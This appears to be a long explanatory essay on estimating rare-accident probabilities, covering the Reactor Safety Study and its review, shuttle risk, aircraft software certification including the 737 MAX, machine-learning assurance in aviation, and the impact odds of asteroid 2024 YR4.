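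An imaginary reactor loses grid power once every ten years. It has two identical cooling systems, A and B, and either one can keep the fuel cool. In each system, the pump fails to start 4 times in 1,000, a valve sticks 3 times in 1,000, and maintenance crews leave the system switched off 3 times in 1,000. Any one of these faults disables the system, so each system's chance of failure is about 10 in 1,000, or 0.01.

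| Path after the power loss | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| A works | 0.1 × 0.99 | 0.099 |
| A fails, B works | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.00099 |
| A and B both fail: core damage | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.00001 |

The estimated probability of a core melt is one in 100,000 per year. Analysts can calculate this without observing a core melt, from the rates of failures such as power cuts and stuck valves, which are common enough to count.

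But the last row multiplies 0.01 by 0.01, which is correct only if A and B fail independently. Suppose that one in ten of each system's failures has a cause that disables both systems at once, such as a flood in the room where both pumps stand. Each system is exactly as reliable as before. The chance that both fail is now

0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.00108,

and the rate of core damage is 0.1 × 0.00108, or about one in 9,300 per year. That is 11 times the first answer.

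Extra equipment does not necessarily help. Adding a third identical system lowers the calculated rate to one in ten million if the three fail independently, but the rate stays at about one in 10,000 if the flood disables all three. Multiplying failure probabilities easily produces very small numbers, and omitting a shared cause can make them wrong by a factor of a thousand.

Shared causes have led to failures at working plants. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around cables that served several safety systems. One reactor lost its emergency cooling, and the operators kept its fuel under water with a pump installed for another purpose.

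### One in 20,000

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), known as WASH-1400, came out seven months after that fire. The Atomic Energy Commission had started the study in 1972, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took it over when it replaced that agency. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led about 60 people for three years. They traced thousands of possible accidents and calculated the following rates.

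| Accident | Probability per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| Core melt | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10 or more early deaths | 1 in 3 million |
| 100 or more early deaths | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more early deaths | 1 in 100 million |
| 3,300 early deaths, the largest number calculated | about 1 in a billion |

According to the executive summary, a hundred reactors were as likely as a meteorite to kill 1,000 people, and somebody living near a reactor had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in an accident there. Over a lifetime, that adds up to about one in 70 million, which is negligible by the usual de minimis thresholds.

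Those comparisons included only deaths soon after the accident. For an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), the same summary gives about 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, or several thousand cases in total. The table above implies fewer than ten early deaths at the same probability. How the risk from reactors compared with the risk from meteorites therefore depended a good deal on which deaths were included.

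Rasmussen's team could not check the core-melt figure against experience. Commercial reactors of the kind they studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. When an event has not happened in *n* trials, the upper bound on its probability at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*, which here is 3/200, or one in 67 per reactor-year. The calculated figure, one in 20,000, was about 300 times lower, and that difference depended entirely on the trees and the numbers the team had put into them.

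The team said that its probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, so the probability of a core melt could be anywhere from one in 4,000 to one in 100,000. It conceded that nobody could prove the list of accidents complete, though it thought a serious omission unlikely. It declined to say whether the risk was acceptable, because it thought a broader part of society should decide that.

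### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the calculations, and Congressman Morris Udall complained about the executive summary. In 1977 the Commission asked the physicist Harold Lewis to lead an outside review and chose both critics and defenders of the study to work with him. The group published its *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* the next year (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). They approved of event trees and fault trees, which they regarded as plain logic. They could not tell whether the estimate of one in 20,000 was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty. Interviewed for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television programme *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right and that there was no way to measure whether they were.

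Some of the trouble was that many parts had too few recorded failures, or had records only from roughly similar equipment. Real events also do not always fit the yes-or-no branches of a tree, since a valve can leak a little and a fire can be small or large. After reading other specialists' comments, Lewis and colleagues were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error added as little to the risk as the study claimed.

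Common-cause failures were even harder to estimate. For some of them, Rasmussen's team had calculated one probability assuming the parts failed independently and another assuming they always failed together, then taken the geometric mean of the two. In the imaginary reactor above, these extremes for losing both cooling systems are 0.0001 and 0.01, and their geometric mean is 0.001. That happens to be close to the answer with the flood, but the calculation used no information about floods or pumps, and the probability at a different plant could be at either extreme.

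Some of the errors made reactors look less safe. The study gave operators no credit for improvising, although improvisation had saved the reactor at Browns Ferry, and it often used regulators' cautious assumptions. Lewis and colleagues found no way to weigh these errors against the others. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* reached a firmer conclusion. It estimated that the study's average results were about 12 times too high, and that they might at worst be too low by a factor of just under four. Like Lewis and colleagues, it found the error bars far too narrow, by a factor of 13.

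The review approved of using expert judgement in a reactor calculation if the experts knew enough for their probabilities to be credible. Its example of good subjective probabilities was the final betting odds in horse racing, which agree remarkably well with the results over the long run. But bettors see the result of every race and lose money when they are wrong, and in 1978 nobody had any experience of judging how often a large commercial reactor melts. Frank von Hippel, one of the reviewers, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence in a core-melt rate well below the limit set by experience. US reactors had by then run for about 300 reactor-years, so that limit was roughly one in 100 per reactor-year.

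The reviewers also complained that outsiders could hardly follow any calculation from start to finish, which had made proper peer review very difficult. The executive summary, the only part most people read, did not describe the report fairly. Historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have since written that the summary presented the low probabilities more confidently than the limited data justified.

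The Commission accepted the findings. In January 1979, its chairman sent Congress a statement in which the Commission withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). The Commission still supported wider use of the method. Staff could use it to compare designs or types of accident, but they could not make the study's probabilities the main basis for any regulatory decision. Anyone who compared reactors with other hazards had to mention how hard it is to trust an estimate far below what experience can confirm.

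Ten weeks later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Its normal supply of cooling water stopped, a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and the operators, misreading their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had rightly named small leaks, human error and disturbances like the loss of normal cooling water as important sources of risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained the previous September that the Commission's research and regulation did not reflect this. If the true rate had been one in 20,000, the chance of a core melt so early in the history of US reactors would have been only about 2%, so the study's total now looked too low.

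### Safety goals that are not licence conditions

The accident also led officials to ask how safe a reactor should be. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes the seven years of proposals that followed. In 1986 the Commission decided that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the lives of individual people, and that its risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity. It gave numerical objectives for two kinds of death:

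- For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

The first objective is the goal of one in two million per year that Adler listed among the de minimis thresholds. The second is about two in a million per year, since roughly two Americans in 1,000 die of cancer annually. Over 70 years that adds up to 140 in a million, 140 times the threshold for cleaning up an old waste site. The Commission considered 0.1% low enough that neighbours would have no special reason to worry, but did not treat it as the point where a risk becomes significant.

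Analysts have to compare their mean estimate with these objectives, so a plant is less likely to meet them when its accident rate is more uncertain. Suppose the core-damage rate is equally likely to be one in 100,000, one in 20,000 or one in 4,000. The middle value is one in 20,000, but the mean is about one in 9,700 because the worst case raises the average so much. In 1990 the Commission adopted a core-damage benchmark of one in 10,000, which this plant would meet on its middle value but just miss on its mean.

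The 1983 draft of the policy left out sabotage because there was no basis for measuring the risk. The final version suggested that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. Staff tried for years to define a "large release" and gave up in 1993 after finding that any definition would be far stricter than the policy's two health objectives.

To get a licence, an owner had to comply with the ordinary regulations on design, construction and operation. Meeting the health objectives has never been a condition. In 1990 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed a sample of plants and found that they did better than the objectives, but it still considered the calculations too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. Officials used the objectives to help judge whether the regulations were strict enough. According to the Commission, the objectives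 mainly influenced decisions about whether existing plants had to add new safety features.

### Experts where there were no data

By the late 1980s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a successor to Rasmussen's study, NUREG-1150, a set of risk assessments for five US plants. Critics of the first draft objected to how it had collected expert opinion, among other things. The Commission wanted to use the results in its policy on severe accidents, so in June 1989 it set up a special peer review committee as an outside check on the methods and conclusions. The final report appeared in 1990.

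The analysts could not use component records to answer many questions about what happens after a core starts to melt. In some boiling-water reactors, for example, molten fuel might spread across the floor and burn through the steel shell of the containment, but nobody had tested this in a real reactor. For such questions the analysts used structured expert elicitation. They recruited panels of specialists, trained them to express their beliefs as probabilities, and gave them the existing calculations and test results to study. The specialists presented their own analyses to one another. Interviewers then questioned each specialist separately and recorded the probabilities and the reasons for them. The analysts averaged the probabilities, giving every specialist equal weight instead of weighting them by their scores on test questions.

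This was a large improvement on the poll of 1957, because critics could read an expert's reasons for choosing a number and dispute them. But averaging the experts' answers can still hide disagreement. Some experts were almost sure that the steel shell would fail, and others were almost sure that it would hold. The average of such answers is near one half, a probability that hardly anyone on the panel believed. The experts disagreed about physics, and further research could settle the question.

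The core-damage rates depended less on expert judgement because there were more records to draw on. Mean estimates for accidents that begin inside the plant included about one in 25,000 per year for Surry in Virginia and one in 250,000 for Grand Gulf in Mississippi. A single figure for all reactors, such as the 1975 estimate of one in 20,000, doesn't show differences this large.

### Five melted cores, or three accidents

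The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At the 1975 rate, we would expect one core melt in that time. Most counts include five: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. The figures for reactor-years below are rounded.

| What is counted | Events | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melted cores at the three sites | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
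| The same, plus older partial melts at Fermi 1 (US), Lucens (Switzerland) and Saint-Laurent (France, twice) | 9 | 20,000 | 1 in 2,200 |
| Accidents, with Fukushima as one | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Accidents in pressurised-water and boiling-water reactors, the types that Rasmussen studied | 2 | 16,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| US reactors of those types | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

Every row gives an accident rate higher than one in 20,000, but not every row is strong evidence against that estimate. If one meltdown is expected, the chance of five or more is about 0.4%, so the first row would be strong evidence if the three Fukushima meltdowns had been independent. They were not, because the earthquake cut the power from the grid and the tsunami then flooded most of the backup generators and electrical equipment. If Fukushima counts as one accident, the chance of three or more is about 8%. If Chernobyl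 is also left out because its design was different, the chance of two or more is about 19%, and an estimate of one in 20,000 could easily be right.

A core-melt rate lower than the 1975 estimate is harder to defend. If that estimate was 12 times too high, as the Science Applications comparison would suggest, the true rate would be about one in 240,000 per reactor-year. The chance of at least two accidents in 16,000 reactor-years would then be about 0.2%.

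None of these rates can be applied directly to a reactor running today, because owners changed their plants after each accident and the averages mix old designs with new ones. Analysts must also choose whether to put Lucens, a small experimental reactor, in the same reference class as a large commercial plant. Even so, the rates range only from about one in 2,000 to one in 8,000, a much narrower range than analysts could have justified from experience in 1975.

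Rasmussen's team had mixed success in predicting the consequences of accidents. It expected the most likely core melt to cause no early deaths, and radiation caused none at Three Mile Island or Fukushima. But the worst accident it calculated, with a chance of about one in a billion, would have forced people to leave 290 square miles, while the Japanese government kept evacuation orders on roughly 440 square miles around Fukushima. The comparison is imperfect because three reactors melted at Fukushima and Japan used its own radiation limit for evacuation.

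### The space shuttle

NASA's managers made a much larger error than Rasmussen did. After the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, they told the presidential inquiry that they had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000 per flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the inquiry, asked NASA's engineers, who put the risk at about one in 100. *Big Bang, Low Bar* takes both figures from Feynman's appendix to the inquiry's report.

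If the managers' figure were right, NASA could have expected to lose one shuttle in 274 years of daily launches. When the programme ended in 2011, it had lost two in 135 flights, or one in 68. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights would have been about 39% at the engineers' figure and roughly one in a million at the managers'.

The engineers also relied on judgement, but they had a reference class to base it on. Feynman cited a review of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed, or about one in 24. He thought that mature rockets might achieve a failure rate of one in 50, and that very careful selection and inspection of parts might bring this to one in 100. He could find no comparable record to support the estimate of one in 100,000. Neither side had a full probabilistic risk assessment, so both estimates were guesses, but the engineers' was much better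 because it stayed close to the failure record of earlier rockets.

### Comparisons and totals

A risk assessment can be very useful to a regulator who doesn't believe its total. In one type of reactor that Rasmussen's team studied, the largest contribution to the core-melt rate came from a problem with check valves, which let water flow in only one direction. Lewis and colleagues noted that by 1978 the reactors with this problem had already been dealt with. The repair was worth making whether the total was one in 20,000 or one in 2,000. A fault tree also lets an opponent ask where the failure rate for a particular pump came from, which nobody could have done with the 1957 poll.

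Comparisons between designs are more reliable than estimates of their total accident rates because many errors affect both designs equally. If the analysts overestimate how often the grid fails, two cooling designs both look worse than they are, but the better one still has the lower estimated rate. Omitting a common cause, however, can make the worse design look better. Suppose the owner of the imaginary reactor can add either a third identical cooling system, which fails 1% of the time, or one of a different design in another building, which fails 2% of the time. If all failures are independent, adding the identical system gives half the core-damage rate of adding the other. With the flood included, the rate stays at about one in 10,000 with the identical system but falls to about one in 460,000 with the system in the other building.

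Much of the judgement in these assessments concerns what to leave out. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the industry, objected that plant risk studies assume that ageing causes no damage, although ageing materials had killed four workers. The studies also treat the reactor vessel as unable to fail, even though brittle steel in the vessel had led to the closure of the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts. And they assume that workers make far fewer mistakes than operating experience suggests. Assumptions of this kind remove branches from the tree, which lowers the total without widening its error bar.

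The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now combines calculated probabilities with engineering judgement. Weinberg hoped instead for reactors that the laws of physics would keep from melting, because regulators could then largely ignore the uncertainty in core-melt predictions. He admitted that a perfectly safe reactor is usually unaffordable.

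## Aircraft software: a requirement too strict to test

Pumps and valves fail often enough that analysts could count the failures and calculate a core-melt rate for reactors. Software doesn't wear out, but it fails in situations that its programmers handled wrongly. Many airliners rely on software to move their control surfaces, but nobody can test a program for long enough to show that it meets the airliner limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Regulators therefore leave software out of the calculation and judge it by how carefully it was developed.

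### Where one in a billion came from

The US regulation requires a catastrophic failure condition, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, to be "extremely improbable". *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains that nobody should expect such a failure during the working life of all aircraft of a given type. For manufacturers who calculate a probability, this means about one in a billion or less per flight hour.

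British regulators derived the one-in-a-billion limit for Concorde and then for airliners in general. In the 1960s they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of one in 10 million per flight hour for all system failures together. Adding up the probabilities of every possible failure proved impractical, so they assumed that an airliner had at most 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, which is one in a billion. If an airliner has more than 100 such conditions, the total can exceed the limit even when each condition stays within its share. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982.

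The limit is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of suffering the failure at least once in 30 years (which implies about 100 million flight hours across the fleet). They thought the limit reasonable for each critical system because an aircraft has many of them.

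The FAA also requires that, with rare exceptions, no single failure lead to a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is. A calculated probability of one in a billion does not exempt a failure that experience indicates can happen. That figure applies mainly to combinations of hardware failures, which engineers analyse with fault trees much like those used for reactors.

### The rule of three

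Suppose a component goes through *n* independent trials without failing, and its true probability of failure in each trial is *p*. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

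*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three, which also gave the limit of one in 67 for the early reactors. For flight software, each hour counts as a trial. Showing a failure rate below one in a billion takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous testing. A thousand computers running in parallel would need 340 years. If the program failed once, the tester would need about 4.7 billion hours in total for the same claim.

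Even the fleet's entire service life would be too short to show that the software meets the limit. If the 1,000 aircraft flew 100 million hours in total before retirement without a catastrophic software failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would still be one in 33 million per hour, 30 times the limit.

The rule also assumes that every hour of testing is alike. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that this is usually false for software. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run without failure for 35,040 hours, and fail the next day. They object to giving software a failure rate at all, because a program that fails in certain circumstances will always fail when exactly the same circumstances recur. The usual reply is that nobody knows when those circumstances will arise, so the failures are still random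 to the operator. That seems right for an unusual gust of wind, for example, but not for a calendar date. If Daniels and Tudor are right about a particular program, even three billion hours of testing might not be enough.

### Attempts to shorten the test

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, examined ways to get the same assurance with less testing. One was to fix each bug as it appeared and extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug was removed and on 0.08% after its sixth. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, and that the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

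The bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, leaving the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini saw this in test data from a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

Some programs can be tested much faster than they run in use. If a program handles one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that testing would take 1.3 years. But a flight-control program handles ten or more inputs per second, so testing can save little time by skipping the wait between inputs.

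Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem from the Bayesian side, asking what somebody with no prior opinion should believe after a test. If a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After a 1,000-hour test without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and about a one in 1,000 chance of running a million. An engineer who is confident of a million failure-free hours after such a test must have been nearly as confident before it. Littlewood and Strigini would accept strong prior confidence if it had a scientific basis, but they found none strong enough. Mathematical proofs, for example, can contain mistakes, and they apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may differ from the real aircraft.

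### Three programs and a vote

Engineers guard against hardware faults by installing several computers. The extra computers do not help if they all run the same faulty program, so some designers have separate teams write different versions from one specification. The aircraft then uses the output that most versions agree on.

Butler and Finelli give an example with three versions of a program, each of which fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, at least two versions fail on the same run about three times in a trillion. At one run per second, that is roughly one failure in 90 million hours. Engineers could confirm the one-in-a-million figure for each version with three million clean runs, which take only five weeks. This reduction in testing time depends entirely on the assumption of independence. Without it, the failure rate of the combined system could be anything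 from zero to about one in 100 per hour.

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that versions fail independently by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have under that assumption. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one input in 1,000 is hard, and each version gets a tenth of the hard inputs wrong and all the others right. Each version then fails once in 10,000 inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together once in 100 million inputs. But even if the two teams never spoke to each other, their versions would fail together once in 100,000 inputs.

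An experiment on very reliable programs could not settle the matter either. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not include a joint failure.

Separate versions still help. Daniels and Tudor cite a later analysis of the Knight and Leveson data, which found that a majority vote among three versions was five to nine times as reliable as a single version. That gain is worthwhile, but far smaller than the factor of a thousand or more that independence seems to imply. Voting also does not protect against errors in the specification, which every team shares. Regulators have disagreed about how much to rely on this approach. For flight controls, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has refused to accept careful development as the only protection against an error that disables everything at once. In 2022 EASA was still trying to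 agree a common position with the FAA.

### A process in place of a probability

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988) said that it was "not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" left after testing. It referred manufacturers to an industry standard, DO-178A. An attempt to set numerical requirements for that standard had been abandoned because the available methods were not trusted. The current version, DO-178C (2011), warns that developing software to a given level does not imply any failure rate.

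The manufacturer first classifies each failure by its worst effect. The class determines the maximum probability allowed for a hardware failure and, for software, how much work the developers must do.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
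| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |

The objectives include writing down requirements, tracing the code back to them, and testing the code against them. At level A, someone other than the developer must check many of the results, and the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

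Littlewood and Strigini objected that this replaces an unverifiable requirement with evidence that falls far short of it. If the one-in-a-billion requirement comes from an analysis of the risk to passengers, it should cover every cause of a crash, including programming errors. Under the present rules, a manufacturer can calculate a one-in-a-billion probability of losing flight control without including the software. Plant risk studies similarly treated reactor vessels as unable to fail.

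They preferred to design systems that depend less on software. Draft British guidance for nuclear plants, for instance, told analysts never to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, 30,000 test demands without a failure would support that figure. Separate safety equipment has to provide the rest of the protection. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, adds that engineers can sometimes measure software reliability, and that those who only follow a standard in such cases may miss chances to reduce the risk.

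### What the service record supports

The FAA answers that it has kept the Concorde numbers because aircraft designed with them, along with the ban on single failures and a good deal of engineering judgement, have been acceptably safe in service. Defenders of DO-178 commonly add that no fatal airliner crash has been traced to certified software that failed to meet its specification.

This record is evidence. If aircraft with critical software have flown a billion hours without such a crash, the upper bound on the average rate is three in a billion per hour. But that average covers many programs, and a regulator has to decide about a new one. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this too. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, somebody who began with no opinion should put the chance of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 20 successes, there is still a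 one in 22 chance that the next program will miss the limit. Even this estimate is optimistic, because nobody can confirm that the first 20 programs met it.

Careful development may be better evidence that a program has no dangerous fault than that it fails at a particular rate. If careful development makes a regulator 90% confident that there is no such fault, the chance that the fleet of 1,000 aircraft ever has a catastrophic software failure is at most 10%. That is about the same chance as with a failure rate of one in a billion per hour. A regulator could plausibly reach 90% confidence from past projects, so this is the best argument for relying on the development process.

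The two situations are not equally safe, however. If the program contains a dangerous fault, that fault need not be rare. A fault that caused a crash every 100,000 flight hours would bring down the first of those 1,000 aircraft in about two weeks on average.

### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with a program called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was dangerously high relative to the airflow. False sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. MCAS had worked as specified, and the mistake was in how its hazards had been classified.

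Boeing had classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within a few seconds. The rules allow a major failure to happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours, and they allow a single fault to cause it. MCAS used one sensor at a time. If Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic, the limit would have been 10,000 times stricter, and the rules would not have allowed one faulty sensor to trigger it.

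Boeing checked its assumption in a simulator, but it simulated only the unwanted tail movement, not the sensor fault that caused it. In the real flights, the sensor's false reading also set off a stall warning and made the pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagree. As early as 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic.

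After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nothing changed, although the rule is meant to exclude failures expected to happen even once. The FAA reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash happened about three months later.

The FAA still considers it infeasible to calculate the probability that a crew will make a mistake. If the warnings of a malfunction are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, a manufacturer may assume that the pilots will correct it. This amounts to setting the probability of pilot error to zero in the risk calculation. But if a malfunction happens once in 100,000 hours and 1% of crews fail to correct it, the crash rate is one per 10 million hours, which is 100 times the limit for a catastrophic failure.

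In 2020 Congress told the FAA to make manufacturers document how quickly they expect pilots to respond to failures. Under the 2024 guidance that carries this out, manufacturers should confirm that the warnings will appear and that crews will recognise them, and consider what happens if the crew does nothing. They should consult pilots and specialists in human behaviour, and may have to test complicated cases in a simulator or in flight. These checks make a bad assumption easier to catch, but they don't produce a probability.

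### Machine learning

Machine learning makes it harder to rely on process. Under DO-178C, reviewers can trace each part of a program back to a written requirement. A neural network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers learned from examples, and nobody writes a requirement for each one. The code that runs the network is mostly multiplication and addition, so tests can exercise every line and still reveal very little about what the network will do.

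In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed rules on AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers systems that assist people and systems that work together with them, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025).

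In a 2026 paper, EASA describes the evidence it wants from developers. They should state the system's intended operating conditions and show that it works safely and reliably within them. They also have to control how they collect and label data, check that the data are representative, test the system's robustness, and monitor its performance. These steps have to connect to the aircraft's ordinary safety assessment. The assurance still relies mostly on the development process, but much of the scrutiny has moved from the code to the data.

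Developers can measure how often a network makes mistakes on test data, but the rule of three limits what this can show. Suppose an obstacle-detection network classifies three million independent test images without an error. The upper bound is then one error in a million images. At ten images per second, the network handles 36,000 an hour, so the test cannot rule out an error about every 28 hours. Some errors would be harmless, and a system that compares successive images could correct others. But to reach one in a billion, a designer needs something else on board that catches the network's mistakes. In the systems that EASA's first proposal covers, that will often be a pilot, who has to notice errors in a system that is nearly always right.

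## Asteroids and particle colliders: probabilities from physics

Aircraft regulators judge new software by how it was developed, because nobody has a tested theory of how often it will fail. Astronomers, however, can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from a tested theory of how asteroids move. In February 2025 they put the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth on 22 December 2032 at 3.1%, and within a week they had cut it to 0.004%. With no past cases to count, they calculated both figures from the law of gravity and several hundred measurements of the asteroid's position.

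Physicists have also used theory to argue that particle colliders will not destroy the Earth. The probabilities in those arguments are so small that a mistake in the reasoning may be much more likely than the disaster.

### From points of light to a percentage

A telescope in Chile first detected the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it passed Earth. A telescope image shows only where an asteroid appears among the stars at a given moment. Analysts look for the orbit that best fits all the measured positions, giving more weight to the more precise measurements. Because every measurement contains some error, many slightly different orbits fit almost equally well.

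A computer draws a large sample of these orbits, with the better-fitting ones appearing more often, and follows each forward to 2032. The share that ends in a collision is the impact probability. *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (2025) did this for the Moon, which 2024 YR4 might also have hit. Of about 10,000 simulated asteroids, 410 struck the Moon, which gives a probability of 4.1%.

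Astronomers knew the plane of the asteroid's orbit well, but were less sure how far along the orbit it would be. Its possible positions in December 2032 therefore formed a long, thin strip, and a single coordinate along that strip is nearly enough to calculate the probability by hand. De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, give the numbers. Before their observations, the best estimate of the coordinate was −269,000 km, with a standard deviation of 23,000 km. The asteroid would hit the Moon if the true value lay between −260,500 and −257,870 km. These limits are 0.370 and 0.484 standard deviations above the best estimate. If the errors follow a bell curve, and Φ(*x*) is the share of the curve below *x* standard deviations, then

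P(impact) = Φ(0.484) − Φ(0.370) = 0.686 − 0.644 = 0.042

That is 4.2%, and NASA's own figure was 4.3%.

The asteroid is already on a path that either hits or misses Earth, and the percentage reflects astronomers' uncertainty about that path. In this respect it resembles a subjective probability, but anyone with the same measurements and theory will get roughly the same answer.

### Up to 3.1% and down again

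The table gives estimates by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Most of them appear in Borzych (2025), *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review that an Air Force colonel wrote while working at NASA.

| Date | Chance of hitting Earth in 2032 |
|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | about 0.05% |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% |
| 27 January | 1.2% |
| Early February | 1.9% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
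| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 23 February | 0.004% |

The estimated impact probability usually rises like this before an asteroid turns out to be harmless. Richard Moissl, head of planetary defence at the European Space Agency (ESA), told CBS News that as the range of the asteroid's possible positions shrinks, Earth takes up a larger part of it.

Suppose the strip of possible positions is a million kilometres long, every position is equally likely, and Earth, which is about 12,700 km wide, lies somewhere inside the strip. The chance of an impact is 1.3%. New measurements then rule out half the strip. The chance doubles to 2.5% if Earth is in the remaining half and drops to zero if it isn't. Both results are equally likely, so their average is still 1.3%.

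If the measurements remove a tenth of the strip at a time, at each step there is a nine in ten chance that Earth stays inside and the impact probability rises by a ninth, and a one in ten chance that the probability falls to zero. The probability is therefore more likely to rise than fall at the next step, although the asteroid will most probably miss. Paul Chodas, director of the NASA centre that made the estimates, said on 22 January that the figure could reach 4 or 5% "before (hopefully) dropping to zero."

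The probability had risen from 0.05% to 3.1%, but this was no reason to expect it to keep rising. If analysts could foresee that new data would raise the estimate on average, they should already have raised it.

The impact probability fell after a week without observations around the full moon. By then the asteroid was so faint that only large telescopes could detect it. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026), in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, attribute the drop to measurements from the second half of February, most of them made with some of the largest ground-based telescopes. Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action*, report that on 8 March analysts formally excluded an Earth impact in 2032.

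Meanwhile, the estimated probability of a lunar impact was rising. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) records 0.8% in mid-February, then 1%, then 1.7%. The estimate had reached 4.3% when the asteroid became too faint to see, and astronomers expected to wait until 2028 to observe it again. But in February 2026 the James Webb Space Telescope photographed it, which de Wit and colleagues describe as the faintest detection of a near-Earth object so far. The new coordinate was −280,610 km, with a standard deviation of only 720 km. NASA (2026) ruled out a lunar impact and noted that the orbit had not changed and that astronomers simply knew it more precisely. The asteroid should pass about 21,200 km above the lunar surface.

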